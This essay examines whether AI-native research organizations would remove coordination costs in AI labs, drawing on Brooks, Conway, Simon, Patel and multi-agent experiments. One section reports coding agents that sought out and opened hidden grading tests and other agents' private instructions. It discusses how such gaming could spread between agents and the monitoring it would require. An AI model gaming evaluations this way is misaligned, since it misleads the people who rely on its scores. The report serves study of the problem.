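# Whether AI-native research organizations would remove the human coordination bottleneck

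## What coordination does in an AI lab, and why tests of AI agents leave it out

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have many people working on a few models at once. These people share computing clusters, change the same code and wait for each other's results, so coordinating their work takes a lot of effort. AI agents (AI models that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web access) now do a growing share of the research. People who study AI progress disagree about whether agents will also remove the effort of coordination, and forecasts of how fast AI could speed up its own development depend partly on the answer.

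One view is that labs will rebuild themselves around agents, leaving so little human organization that skill at fitting into one will stop mattering. The opposing view is that any large research effort has machines to share, results to check and decisions that someone must answer for, so its workers have to coordinate whether or not they are human. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) combines parts of both views. It suggests that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, but that they would still have to divide the work and combine the results, and that only a finite number of them could do so productively at any moment.

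### Coordination, its cost and the bottleneck

Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that do not depend on each other need no coordination. The survey paired common kinds of dependency with ways of handling them. Two workers who need the same scarce machine can queue for it, bid for it, follow a priority order or let a manager decide. A worker who needs what another produces has to know when it is ready and receive it in a usable form. Some activities must happen at the same time. When a group splits a goal into parts, someone has to choose the goal and how to split it.

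Malone and Crowston meant their definition of coordination to cover computer systems and even biological ones, as well as people. One of the most important differences they saw between human and computer systems was that motives and emotions matter far more among humans, whereas a programmer controls the incentives of a program module. In a lab, coordination means managing the dependencies between pieces of work that different workers do, human or AI. This includes both planning meetings and the software that decides whose job runs next on a cluster, so a lab could abolish every meeting and still be coordinating.

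Coordination cost is the time (including delays), money and computing that a lab spends on coordination instead of on the work itself. A coordination bottleneck exists when coordination, rather than skill, labour or computing power, limits how fast the lab progresses. A lab can have a high coordination cost without having a coordination bottleneck. For example, its chips might run day and night on worthwhile experiments, but there might be too few chips to keep up. Better scheduling might improve the order in which experiments run, but some would still have to wait.

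An AI-native research organization designs its roles, tools and procedures for AI agents as the main workers, instead of adapting them from human teams. Using agents heavily does not make an organization AI-native. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) puts agent effort in the company's research organization at 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so agents were already the main workers by running time. Yet people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

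### How one improvement reaches the main model

OpenAI describes much of AI research as aiming to get a new improvement into one of its core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations and the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the most successful ideas into a core training run, the large run that produces a lab's main model. A hypothetical example, a new way of filtering training data, shows where workers depend on each other in this process.

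1. A researcher has the idea, and someone decides that it deserves time. A sensible decision takes account of what other teams are already trying, since two teams that unknowingly test the same filter waste one team's work.
2. The researcher, or an agent, writes the code. It has to fit data formats and training software that other teams maintain and keep changing. When those shared tools break, the researcher needs help from whoever understands them.
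3. A small model trains with the filter and another trains without it. This step needs few colleagues, though it does need some chips, and it takes as long as the training takes.
4. The researcher compares the two models on a set of evaluations. Other people probably wrote these, and an error in them distorts every result in the lab that relies on them.
5. Gains on small models do not always survive on large ones, so the filter needs a bigger trial. The chips for that trial have to come from somebody else's experiments. Now the researcher has to argue for the filter against rival ideas, to people who can compare them.
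6. The filter meets the other improvements that have passed their own trials. Each of them beat the old model when tested alone, but a new filter and a new training schedule may partly cancel out, and nobody learns this until someone tries them together.
7. The core training run starts. Every contribution has to be ready by the same date, and a bug in any one of them can damage the model that all the teams share.
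8. Leaders decide whether to release the model, relying on evidence from teams that had no part in building the filter.

OpenAI observes that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole loop. Some of the dependencies are already weakening. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, a dependency of the kind in step 2. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. The dependencies in the sixth step, combining, look harder to reduce. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that expects AI progress to meet steady friction, describes combining as the core of the job. It says the best researchers make many scalable ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving a single metric. The essay also puts over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the later stages of training, which shape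 a model's behaviour) in the last one to three percent of performance, where a gain on one task can easily make the model worse at others.

For a more systematic list of the work there is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database that American economists use to break occupations into tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sorted more than sixty tasks at frontier labs into six phases:

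| Phase | What it covers | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | 1, 5, 6, 8 |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | 1, 2 |
| Build | Code and datasets | 2 |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 4, 5, 6 |
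| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 5, 8 |

Two of the phases, deciding and communicating, consist largely of coordination. The other four involve it whenever one worker's output is another's input. OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by this taxonomy and found that use of the agents had grown in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

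The taxonomy is a good guide to the coordination a lab needs in 2026, but a weaker guide to what an AI-native organization would need. Epoch AI compiled it from existing literature and brainstorming about how labs work now, and warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. For instance, agents may not need a memo of key takeaways if they have other ways to pass on what they found.

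### What a test of one agent measures

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, produces the measure of agent ability that forecasters rely on most. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people took. The measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The suite had 170 tasks, from one-second choices to 30-hour projects, all scored automatically. One of the longer tasks, which takes a person about eight hours, is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

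An agent on that task does something like step 2 above, with a little of steps 3 and 4. Nobody else is editing the program, no other project needs the chips, the result does not have to work alongside anyone else's, and the scoring rule already exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task in the suite requires cooperating or competing with humans or other agents, while real machine-learning research involves coordinating with managers and colleagues.

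To estimate how much such simplifications matter, they scored the longer tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors, including real-time coordination, scarce resources and novelty. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas they put writing a good research paper somewhere between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is fair evidence that messiness alone doesn't stop agents from improving. We can infer little about coordination from it, because even the messier half involved no colleagues.

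In a small experiment using a handful of real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The agents' performance was in line with the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Much of the maintainers' advantage presumably came from knowing what they and their colleagues had built and why. Test designers usually exclude this advantage by choosing tasks that don't need such background.

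The gap grows with the length of the task. METR (2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors, points out that most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration. If a model reached a time horizon of three years, that could mean it can replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project without a manager. According to the note, there is no right answer yet, because no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a human.

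Test designers have practical reasons for leaving coordination out. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that clean tasks are easier to specify and to grade repeatably. A realistic test of running a research programme would need a lab's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Labs keep these private, and any public substitute may already be in the models' training data. The workshop's organizers knew of no benchmark for the two most senior kinds of research work, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They define strategy to include prioritizing and orchestrating other people's work. In an earlier study, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers what future tests should cover. Two stressed the organization of large training runs, including the allocation of computing power, but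 nobody proposed a concrete test for it.

Some tests do include other parties. TheAgentCompany, which Kwa and colleagues cite, places an agent in a simulated firm with simulated co-workers. But getting answers from a simulated co-worker takes far less coordination than sharing one training run among forty teams.

### From test scores to the speed of research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that rising benchmark scores can show that automated AI research is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Amdahl's law explains why the distance is hard to judge. The law comes from a 1967 computer architecture paper on parallel processors, according to *AI's most important number has never been measured*. Writers on AI, including Duraisamy (2025) in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, now apply it to research.

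Let a job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that AI accelerates, by a factor s. The accelerated share now takes p/s. The rest takes 1 − p, as before. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work is untouched, then p is 0.5, and however large s becomes the whole can at most double in speed.

A test on isolated tasks helps estimate s for the kind of work it contains, but it provides almost no information about p. Estimating p requires data from real workplaces. According to METR's note, converting a time horizon into a research speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and doing the remaining work by hand. Even those measurements would cover one person's task, not a lab's whole process from idea to release.

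Amdahl's law is arithmetic that both sides of the argument can accept, but it assumes that one part of the job follows the other. A researcher who starts a second experiment while the first waits for chips recovers some of the lost time, though the first improvement arrives no sooner. The law also treats p as fixed, which both sides can dispute. People who expect AI-native organizations think redesign will shrink the untouched part, perhaps to very little, in which case scores on isolated tasks would be a better guide to the future than they look today. People who expect coordination to persist can reply that the untouched part may even grow. If agents produce ten times as many promising data filters, there are ten times as many to try out together before the next core training run.

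## Which coordination costs come from people and which come from the work

Rebuilding a lab around agents can shrink the untouched part of research only if the costs in that part depend on who does the work. Some clearly do, such as morning meetings, which workers who never slept and read every message immediately would not need. Other costs would be much the same for any worker.

Coordination costs come from people, the work itself, outsiders and AI agents. People speak slowly, sleep, need training, change jobs, and care about their careers as well as the project. The work requires coordination because programs must exchange data in a format they can all read, two experiments cannot use the same chips at once, and separate improvements have to function together in one model. The law, owners and customers require reports, contracts and someone to answer for decisions. AI agents add new difficulties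 because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may remember nothing from an earlier session, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### The replacement test

One way to classify most coordination costs is to imagine replacing every employee with a fast, tireless worker who shares the organization's goals. Any cost that would disappear comes from people. The rest come from the work itself or from outside the organization, and a cost comes from outside if it would disappear once outsiders required nothing.

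| Case | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Daily team meeting | Finding a time, slow talk, updates meant to impress a manager | Passing on changes that affect someone else's work |
| Training a new hire | Weeks of learning, the trainer's lost time, starting again when someone leaves | Supplying the project's goals, plan and current state |
| Two incompatible code changes | Attachment to one's own version | The conflict, and the need to merge or choose |
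| Queue for processors | Lobbying and hoarding | Scarcity, and so the need for an order |
| Naming convention | Arguments about taste, lapses | The need for a single convention, and the work of changing it |
| Approval of a release | Full diaries, office politics | Checking the evidence, and any sign-off that outsiders require |

All six cases combine costs from people and costs from the work, but in very different proportions. The meeting is mostly a human cost. The code conflict comes almost entirely from the work, and Malone and Crowston describe a version of it with no people involved. Two computer processes read the same bank balance, each adds a deposit and writes back its total, and whichever writes last erases the other's deposit. An account with $100 that receives $20 and $30 ends up with $120 or $130 instead of $150.

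The processor queue is easy to misjudge because complaints about it focus on the part people cause. Malone and Crowston note that managers may draw resources away from other activities to increase their own power. Workers who shared the lab's goals wouldn't do this, but they would still want more chips than the lab had.

Release approval involves three of the sources, and its outside demands don't depend on how many people the lab employs. Brooks (1975) passes on a similar observation in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays on managing large software projects. A team of ten needs a full-time administrator only if its relationship with the customer creates substantial legal, contractual, reporting or financial work.

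Even good records seldom show how much each source contributes. Brooks describes a software manager, Charles Portman, whose teams took about twice as long as they had estimated. Daily logs showed that the teams spent only half of the working week programming and debugging, which accounted for the whole error. The rest went to machine downtime, urgent unrelated jobs, meetings, paperwork, company business, sickness and personal time. Under the replacement test, sickness would disappear, while machine downtime and an unknown share of the meetings and paperwork would remain. Brooks does not break down the lost time by cause, so most of it could have come from the people or from the work.

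### Brooks's count of pairs

Brooks's target was the man-month, a unit of effort that treats people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable, he argued, only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in picking cotton. Otherwise a larger team has to bear two extra burdens. Each newcomer needs training, which costs the same for every person added. And if each part of the task has to be separately coordinated with every other part, then n parts need

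n(n − 1) / 2

links. Each part has n − 1 partners, and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice. Ten workers with a part each make 45 pairs, and 100 workers make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in workers produces 110 times as many pairs. Meetings of three or more come on top of this.

Brooks concluded from these burdens that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now known as Brooks's law, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification. In his worked example, the pair count causes very little of the delay. Three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work for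 five people in the final month. They also have to redivide the job and test it for longer. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

If the two newcomers already know the project, the five workers have ten person-months available in the last two months and need nine. The project finishes on time if redividing the work and extra testing take no more than the remaining person-month. Most of the delay was training, which is a human cost, while the number of pairs of workers rose only from three to ten.

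In large teams the pairs matter more. Brooks first gave the formula for parts of a task and only later for workers. People don't determine how many links there are between parts, but they do make each link harder to use, because they talk slowly and misunderstand each other. In a team of 100, each worker has 99 possible partners, compared with nine in a team of ten. If every exchange took one-eleventh of the time, the team of 100 would spend no more of its day talking than a team of ten does now. A team of 1,000 would need exchanges 111 times as fast. Quick communication would therefore allow much larger teams, but it wouldn't remove the limit on team size for a task in which every part depends on every other.

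Few tasks are like that. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, apply the formula to AI agents and point out that it counts the pairs that could communicate, not the messages they send. Brooks's evidence on this was suggestive at best. Joel Aron of IBM compared nine large systems and found that programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year where they interacted very little, 5,000 where they interacted somewhat and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. But the programs that required a lot of interaction were probably also harder to write. Discussing similar figures from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Brooks admitted that he couldn't tell whether the complexity was the reason for having more people or the result of it.

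### How far the work divides

How many pairs need to talk depends on the structure of the work. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within a room even out in hours, but those between rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

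Work with this structure needs far fewer links. If 100 workers all talk to each other, there are 4,950 pairs. If they are split into ten teams of ten, there are 450 pairs within the teams, and a single link between each pair of teams adds 45, for a total of 495. The reduction comes from the structure of the task, so it would apply to both agents and people.

But the task has to be nearly decomposable, with parts that can be worked on almost independently. Simon thought that such systems were common in nature but very rare among all the systems one could imagine. AI research seems to divide well at some stages and badly at others. Small trials of a new data filter and of a new training schedule can run for weeks without affecting each other, but once both changes enter a core training run, they can easily interact.

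Simon did assume in one respect that workers are human. He said the number of others a person can deal with is limited because people can hold only one conversation at a time. This limits how many subordinates a manager can have, but doesn't affect whether the work can be divided. A lab could run many copies of a coordinating agent to hold the conversations in parallel, though the copies would then have to reconcile what they had agreed.

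While Simon's argument concerns how a system divides, Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, showed how an organization's divisions shape what it builds. Groups that design interacting parts of a system must agree on an interface, meaning the rules by which the parts connect, while groups whose parts don't interact have nothing to negotiate. The links among the parts therefore match the links among the groups, and Conway concluded that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. In one of his examples, a research organization assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

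Conway later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis, and that Brooks had named the thesis "Conway's Law". The reviewers had a point, since the argument is informal and the examples are anecdotes. Conway also concedes in his notes that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation.

Much of Conway's explanation of why large designs go wrong assumes human workers. A manager whose prestige depends on the size of the budget hires too many people. A manager who fears blame for a missed deadline puts everyone available on the job, even when the original designer would rather keep working on the problem. Workers who shared the organization's goals would do neither, but they would still need to agree on interfaces. Softpanorama's *Conway law*, a web page that reprints Conway's article, gives the example of the Mars Climate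 Orbiter, which NASA lost because one team used US customary units and another used metric. Two tireless teams could make the same mistake if neither checked the other's assumptions.

Conway's argument also gives some support to the view that AI-native organizations would do better. He observed that the need to communicate depends on the current design, and that the first design is almost never the best, so an organization has to be flexible. Reorganizing people is slow and often painful. A lab could presumably regroup its agents in minutes each time the design changed, which might help more than faster communication.

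### Hierarchies and shared records

Organizations have long had ways to avoid having every pair of workers talk. A hierarchy in which everyone but the head has one superior connects 100 workers with 99 links, but a message between distant branches has to pass through several managers. Brooks thought hierarchy suited authority much better than communication, which forms a network. He explained committees and task forces as ways to add the links that the hierarchy leaves out.

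Similar trade-offs arise in computer networks. Malone and Crowston review models of task assignment that apply to both firms and computer networks. Centralized schemes had lower coordination costs but were more vulnerable when a processor failed, while decentralized markets withstood failures but had higher coordination costs. When Wu and colleagues routed AI agents' work through a central coordinator, the number of possible links grew only in proportion to the number of agents, but the system was slower, averaging 214.5 seconds per task against 159.7 for an ordinary coding agent.

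With a shared record, each worker writes down a change once, and everyone else can look it up. On IBM's OS/360 operating system, a project that employed over 1,000 people at its peak, every programmer was supposed to have a full copy of the project workbook. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. About 150 changed pages arrived each day, and filing them took up a significant part of the working day until the project switched to microfiche.

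Filing would not be a burden for agents, and they read quickly. But a shared record replaces talking with reading, and the reading also grows with the square of the team's size. If ten workers each add a page a day and everyone reads everything, they read 100 pages a day in total. A hundred workers would read 10,000. Someone has to decide what each worker can safely ignore. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed shielding programmers from the details of every part but their own. Brooks objected that this relies on complete and precise definitions of all the interfaces, and that a good record helps expose interface errors. Their disagreement was more about the work than about people, so a lab staffed by agents would have to settle it too.

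### Costs that agents bring

The replacement test assumes an ideal worker, so it leaves out the coordination costs that real agents add. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, notes that current agents take in new text during a task but do not update their weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Whatever an agent works out about a project is lost when the session ends, unless the agent or someone else has saved it. In effect, two sessions of the same model are two different workers, and one has to hand over to the other. Replacing people with agents therefore removes human turnover but adds turnover between sessions, which happens much faster.

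Simon's parable of two watchmakers suggests how much dividing work into stable pieces could matter. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts and have to stop whenever the phone rings. One builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and joins them. Simon estimated that, with a one percent chance of interruption at each part, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An AI agent that fills its context window halfway through a job is in a similar position, unless it has left finished, tested pieces that its successor can use. Dividing work this way takes planning, which is itself a form of coordination.

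Shared errors are harder to notice because they make coordination look easy. Copies of one model may agree quickly, but if ten of them overlook the same flaw in a data filter, the lab has in effect had only one review. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the disappointing returns from adding agents to coordination costs, redundant outputs, and limited diversity.

Speed creates a cost as well, since more output means more to fit together. Liang describes this with a stylized model of n people who each direct AI agents. The time to finish a project is

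T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

E is the size of the project and c is the human effort per unit of it. The first term falls as more people share that effort. β is the cost of keeping people's intentions consistent, τ is how fast each person and their agents produce output, and γ is the cost of integrating that output. The team size that minimizes the time is √(cE/(β + γτ)).

With Liang's illustrative values, the best team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that multiply each person's output by ten, the best team has about 18 people and takes 55 units. Setting β to zero, which removes the effort of keeping people's intentions aligned, then reduces the time only to about 45. These figures are weak evidence, because none of the values are measurements and a smaller γ would make the human term matter more. The model's structure is more informative, since faster agents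 raise the integration term but leave β unchanged.

### Delays that are not coordination

Not every delay in a large project is a coordination cost. A lab might have two experiments that each need its whole cluster, one for a day and the other for nine days. Choosing which goes first is coordination. Running the short one first brings its result forward from day 10 to day 1 and delays the long one's from day 9 to day 10. No order can finish both before day 10, because the lab is short of computing power. A second cluster would let both start at once, but the long experiment would still take nine days. Neither better coordination nor more workers can shorten that serial time.

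Brooks illustrated the distinction with pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought many software tasks were similar because debugging is sequential. He said a project's sequential constraints determine the minimum number of months it takes, and the number of independent subtasks determines the maximum number of people who can usefully work on it.

Lack of ability can look like a coordination problem, but a better schedule won't help a team that can't solve its problem. Brooks cites a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. In the same study, programmers working alone spent an average of about 178 hours on a program of about 3,200 words, but less than a quarter as long on a program half that size. Large projects therefore take disproportionately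 longer even for one person, so coordination doesn't account for all of their extra time.

A useful check is whether one worker doing the whole project alone would face the same delay. That worker would still lack chips, get stuck on hard problems and wait nine days for the long experiment. But if a researcher spends two days waiting for a colleague to approve that experiment, those two days are a coordination cost, and nearly all of it would disappear if the colleague answered in a minute.

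## Whether agents would coordinate more cheaply than people

An AI agent could approve a colleague's experiment within a minute, at any hour. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects agents to have much bigger advantages than speed. Patel, who developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a company in which AIs do every job from engineer to chief executive, each able to do basically anything a person can. He thinks people who expect such AI focus too much on how clever each one will be and overlook what a company gains from workers it can copy.

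### Patel's four premises

The part of the argument that concerns coordination rests on four premises.

1. Copies share skill. Once a company has one outstanding AI engineer it can run a thousand, all with the same training, judgment and tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up from experience and struggle to write down).
2. Copies share goals. None of them protects a budget or a career, so the company avoids the principal-agent problem, in which the people doing a job pursue something other than what their employer wants.
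3. Copies can exchange internal states without loss. A model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, and it could hand those numbers to another copy instead of describing them in words.
4. One central model can absorb what every copy learns, and then send out new copies that know all of it.

If all this holds, Patel expects almost no miscommunication and much larger companies. His prediction about size draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that firms exist to avoid the costs of arranging everything through a market. A firm can grow larger when coordinating work inside it costs less.

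Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such companies will work. Patel could still think each premise likely, since four independent premises with a 70% chance each would all be true about 24% of the time. The premises are not really independent, but a lab could save a lot of effort even if only one or two held, so it makes sense to judge them separately.

Patel also doesn't think that easy coordination is enough. Patel, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, notes that a company's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide in a market. Without one, a company can become very efficient at carrying out a plan that no longer makes sense. Agreement among a thousand copies of an AI agent doesn't provide such a measure. For example, the agents could work together smoothly to build a new data filter that doesn't improve the lab's model.

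### What copying gives a lab

The premise about skill is the best supported, because labs already run many copies of one model. A new copy does not need the month of training that caused most of the delay in Brooks's example of a late project. Patel extends the idea to whole teams, arguing that if a small group of agents with complementary skills works well, the company can copy the group and give it another project. A lab can also copy an agent halfway through a job, along with everything the agent has read so far, which no human organization can do with its staff.

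Copies of an agent stop being interchangeable once they have read different things. Suppose a lab copies an agent that is testing data filters, and one copy then discovers a bug in an evaluation. The two copies may then give different answers when asked which filter is best, each sensible given what that copy knows. Someone has to tell the other copy about the bug, as in a human team.

Copies can differ even when they have the same information, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents each planned a new analysis of data from a published study of bacteria. Ten ran on Claude Opus 5.5, ten on GPT-6 Astra and ten on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each plan involved eight decisions, and the agents produced 18 different workflows. If copies of the same model had always agreed, there would have been at most three. Some of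 the variation was harmless, but the agents still produced 11 different designs when compared only on the five decisions that could change the results.

A lab could deal with this by having one agent write a plan for the others to follow, which is still coordination but takes little effort.

Sometimes a lab would want more disagreement among its agents, because copies that choose different workflows can still share the same blind spots. Having a different model check the work could catch some of the errors they miss. But models from different families represent information differently, so a lab that mixes them gives up much of the lossless exchange described in Patel's third premise.

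### Whether copies share the company's goals

Patel's premise requires copies of one model to share their employer's goals, which they might not do even if they agreed with each other about everything.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) came across evidence on this by accident. They had teams of coding agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, write small programs that were graded by hidden tests. No prompt told the agents to look for the tests, but in 234 of 1,902 runs they found and opened them. Destefanis and Aste then did 244 more runs, each with eight agents, using dummy files in place of the real ones. In 80% of those runs an agent opened the dummy test file, and in 66% an agent opened what should have been another agent's private instructions.

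No rule forbade the agents to look, and they openly reported what they found, so this is only mild evidence that they did not share the goals of the people who set the task. The habit would still be a nuisance in a lab. Agents that tune a data filter to the questions in an evaluation will get a good score for a filter that may not help the model, and the score will mislead every team that relies on it.

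Agents might also pick up such habits from each other, so the close contact that keeps a team well informed could also spread cheating. Brooks's pair count leaves out this drawback of communication. Suppose each agent that sees a teammate cheat has a 40% chance of copying it. If two teammates see each cheat, an average of 0.8 would copy it, and the habit would tend to die out. If ten see it, an average of four would copy it, and the habit would tend to spread.

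Patel could reasonably reply that the essay is about much more capable systems than those of 2026, and that labs may learn to train these habits away. Another reply is that people game their targets too, and a lab can read every message its agents send, which few employees would tolerate. Agents may well be easier to keep honest than people. But the lab would have to pay for the monitoring, so it would save less than with workers who shared its goals.

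### Words, internal states and the central model

Today's agents mostly exchange text. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call the resulting overhead a coordination tax. A single agent has its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages, which always leave something out. They cite an earlier figure of 34% for the overlap between agents' views of a shared environment after ten interactions.

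Patel would avoid the tax by having models pass numbers directly to each other, as the layers inside a neural network do. This is plausible for exact copies, because the same numbers mean the same thing in both. It is less plausible for the specialists Patel also expects, which would be smaller models trained to reproduce what the central model can do in a particular field. Their weights would differ, so one specialist's internal state would need translating before another could use it, and translation can lose information just as putting it into words can.

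Even if agents could transfer knowledge perfectly, they would still have to decide what was worth transferring. An agent that received everything fifty colleagues knew would be much like the OS/360 programmers with their five-foot workbook. It could read far faster than they could, but it would still have to work out which parts affected its own job. Patel partly concedes this in a footnote, where he suggests that companies may want AIs to keep communicating in discrete tokens (word-like units, though not necessarily those of a human language), because compressing information forces the sender to find the insight in it. If he is right, some loss in communication is useful, and a well-run AI company would not try to eliminate it.

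In Patel's company, the central model would do much of this sorting. It would learn from every copy's work through written summaries, shared internal states or direct edits to its weights. This would be roughly like the way Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers, but more efficient. For now, a lab has to approximate this with shared notes or another round of training. The lessons may also conflict. If one copy has found that a filter helps small models and another that it harms large ones, the central model must learn when each result applies, which may require a new experiment.

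The central model would also be expensive. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, and thinks it would be worthwhile because a single insight might be worth billions. Much of that money would be a coordination cost, since deciding what everyone should work on is coordination. Patel's company replaces meetings and middle managers with computing. That might be an excellent trade for Google, but it is less attractive for an AI lab that is short of chips, because any chip that runs the chief executive is unavailable for experiments.

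### Teams with no people in them

Several research groups have measured how well teams of agents work together without people. If coordination were difficult mainly because of people, these teams should have little trouble.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks that included financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In others, they worked through a central coordinator, talked to each other as equals, or did both. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

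The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning, where each step limits the next, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On web browsing, teams of equals did 9.2% better. Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45% of a task set. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounted for 37% of the variation in performance.

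Because the team shares one agent's budget, each member has less computing, and the team can do worse than a single agent even if its members coordinate well. A lab that wants an answer sooner might be willing to pay for ten budgets. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which tasks can be divided among agents than about how fast a well-funded lab could work.

Destefanis and Aste measured coordination by logging every message and every use of a shared file. In one of their tasks, each agent held part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to combine the parts. Messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. The number of pairs of agents rose from one to 28, so messages grew more slowly than Brooks's formula would suggest, but much faster than team size. All thirty of these runs succeeded.

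Some of the increase came from overstaffing. The specification had only four parts, so in a team of eight at least four agents had nothing to contribute. Those agents sent 62% of all messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Much of the rest came from pairs of agents contacting each other for the first time, mostly early in a run. Neither source of messages would necessarily keep growing in a well-planned team.

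A second task addressed the overstaffing with a chain of 16 processing steps, so even a team of 16 had a step for everyone. Teams of four, eight and 16 sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages. Destefanis and Aste conclude that messaging stopped growing with team size because the largest teams switched from writing to particular colleagues to addressing everyone at once.

Teams of eight and teams of 16 sent about the same number of messages per run, but the larger teams had more to read because each broadcast went to 15 agents instead of seven. Teams of eight sent 34.6 direct messages and 12.3 broadcasts per run, which makes about 121 readings if every recipient reads everything. Teams of 16 sent 12.2 direct messages and 34.0 broadcasts, which makes about 522. The reading per agent roughly doubled, from 15 messages to 33. Agents read quickly, and all twenty of the 16-agent runs with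 this choice of channels succeeded, so the extra reading did no visible harm at this size, though it might at 1,000 agents.

On a chain of eight steps, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten times for the same reason. The agent calculating the tax had instructions to pass it on unrounded, and the agent formatting the invoice had instructions to round every figure once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs but never settled it. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps, so it saw both instructions and reconciled them.

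Patel could cite this example to show what agents lose by communicating in text, since two agents that pooled everything they knew would have had the whole rule, as the single agent did. A sceptic could reply that the agents were free to send each other their instructions, and that a better channel doesn't help a team that doesn't know what it needs to share. I doubt either argument could be refuted without running the same task with agents that exchange internal states.

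Copies of the same model with the same prompts can organize themselves very differently and still fail in the same way. When Destefanis and Aste ran identical configurations twice, one pair of batches averaged 31.4 and 2.0 messages per run. Yet ten separate teams of eight all failed at the same point, so running the project again with fresh copies would not have helped.

Changing how the agents communicated sometimes helped. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through shared files on the message-heavy task, the agents wrote about 42% fewer tokens, because one file can replace many separate messages. On the four-step version of the chain, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule made eight-agent teams write about 10% more. Merely telling one agent that it was the coordinator had no reliable effect. Kim and colleagues did find gains from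 coordinators, but theirs handled and checked the team's work. In their experiments, teams that pooled separate answers amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator.

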